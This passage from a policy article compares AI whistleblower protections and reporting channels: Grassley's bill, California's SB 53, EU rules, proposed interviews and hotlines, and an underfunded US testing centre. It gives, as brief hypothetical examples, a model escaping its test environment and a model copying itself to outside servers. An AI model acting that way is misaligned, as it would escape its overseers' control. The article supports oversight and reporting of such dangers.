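Grassley's U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover more people than SB 53 and more dangers than the European rules. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to be illegal or reach a set number of deaths.

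An employee could take such a report to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. If the company retaliated, the employee could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department had not decided within 180 days, go to federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get the job back with double the lost pay, plus compensation. The company couldn't use a contract to take these rights away or force the dispute into private arbitration first.

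The phrase "substantial and specific" comes from the law protecting federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before somebody may speak. Judges applying the phrase have considered how likely, how soon and how severe the harm would be. A claim that a particular model can get out of its test environment would probably do well on all three. A claim that competition between companies will end in extinction describes the worst possible harm, but experts disagree widely about its likelihood and timing, so a judge might call it speculative and not protect the employee who made it.

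The bill protects employees who make disclosures but places no duty on the recipients, so a member of Congress could receive a protected disclosure and do nothing with it.

Sen. Chuck Grassley's office says 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the bill, to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Negotiators had still not settled the defence bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the final version leaves out the protections and Grassley's own bill doesn't pass by the end of the session, somebody will have to introduce them again in 2027. Bernie Sanders is expected to chair Cassidy's committee next, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope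 to move quickly*. Sanders has been more alarmed about AI than almost anyone in the Senate, so the committee may be more receptive to the bill under him.

| Channel | Who may report | What counts | What government must do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | Developers, who must, and the public | Critical safety incidents | Review developers' reports and inform the legislature and governor |
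| SB 53, employees | Staff responsible for incident risk | Breaches of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers | Publish anonymous annual summaries from 2027, with no reply owed to the employee |
| EU tool and directive | People connected to the company through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Acknowledge and give feedback, at least if a national authority receives the report |
| Proposed American Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and mishandled dangers | Nothing, unless the person complains of retaliation |

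### Who falls outside

These protections largely leave out outside researchers. The American bill covers people a company pays for work. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in took no payment from OpenAI, which made their findings more credible but would leave them outside the bill. They risk losing access rather than a job at OpenAI. The Associated Press points out that the big AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can do without their evaluations.

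The EU gives outsiders more formal ways to raise a warning. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a national authority. The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert can lead the Commission to demand information or evaluate the model. It does not have to concern a breach, so it is the closest thing to a channel for warnings like Hinton's. But the Commission may decide not to act, and researchers who are not on the panel have to persuade its members to send an alert.

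Employees in the United States who report a danger that breaks no law have uneven protection. Sayidali and colleagues say that most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of legal violations, and that no single federal law covers private employees. Since the late 1990s, British law has protected workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to somebody's health or safety, whether or not anyone is breaking the law. A Google DeepMind employee in London may therefore be better protected than a colleague doing the same work in some American states.

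Employees who warn the public also mostly lack legal protection. SB 53 and the American bill protect reports to officials and managers, but neither lists journalists, outside safety groups or posts on X. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had been talking to outside evaluators, so the bill would probably not have settled their dispute. The EU directive does protect public statements in some cases, mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

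These limits are partly reasonable, because companies have real secrets and publishing details of a security flaw may help criminals exploit it. But confining people to official channels is fair only if those channels work, and there is no good evidence yet on whether any of the AI channels has changed a government decision. The closest evidence is about companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that American companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. Those companies may already have been better managed. Their managers could also usually fix what employees reported, which an official with no power over AI can't do.

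### Interviews and hotlines

Governments could also ask employees what they have seen. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, propose that an American agency regularly interview staff at the leading AI companies. They say the nuclear and aviation industries already hold similar interviews. In one of their scenarios, employees are alarmed by a system that is speeding up AI research but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

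When officials interview a company's staff, employees can raise a concern by answering a question instead of volunteering a warning. If the agency talks to many people at each company, managers can't easily tell who raised a concern. The agency also learns more when it hears no concerns, since 30 engineers each saying privately that they have seen nothing alarming is some reassurance. Companies could still coach their staff, and colleagues who share a mistaken view would repeat it in every interview.

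Wasil and colleagues also want at least one government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. An employee who calls a general emergency line to report that a model is copying itself to outside servers may reach an operator who doesn't know what a model is. They also suggest placing auditors inside companies whose systems matter for national security, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Auditors could look for problems without waiting for someone to call.

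Interviews and hotlines would produce false alarms, which staff would have to sort from real warnings. Good staff can do this with little effort for a few hundred calls a year. A hotline with weak staff could be worse than none, because callers would think they had informed the government when they had only left a message.

### The American testing centre

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a government body can use safety reports only if it can keep sensitive information secure, understands the technology, has the staff and legal authority to respond, and is independent enough to do so impartially. They suggest that specialised agencies might receive reports on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, since few bodies could handle every subject. They named the American AI safety institute as one of the main candidates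 to receive reports.

That institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the Commerce Department's small testing centre. By November 2026, it was poorly equipped to receive anything. According to the Associated Press, its director was hired and fired within days in April. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since then. Other staff have also left. Its budget of $10 million a year has to pay for testing models from companies that spend far more than that on a single training run.

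Testing has also become harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They now have to examine every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake on the way to a correct result. An official who receives a warning from an employee may likewise need someone to read thousands of pages of an agent's activity to find out whether the employee is right.

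The centre's independence is also in doubt. Staff who report informally to a White House office may hesitate to pass on a warning that confirms fears Trump has called a hoax, even if nobody tells them to withhold it.

The centre tests models and helps to write standards but doesn't regulate anyone. Grassley's bill protects disclosures to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, so an engineer who took a troubling test result to the centre might not be covered. Telling a member of Congress would be safer, but the member's office would probably need the centre's help to understand the result.

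In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. OpenAI also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. While the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has assessed a particular warning, or whether its findings led a company or an official to change their plans.
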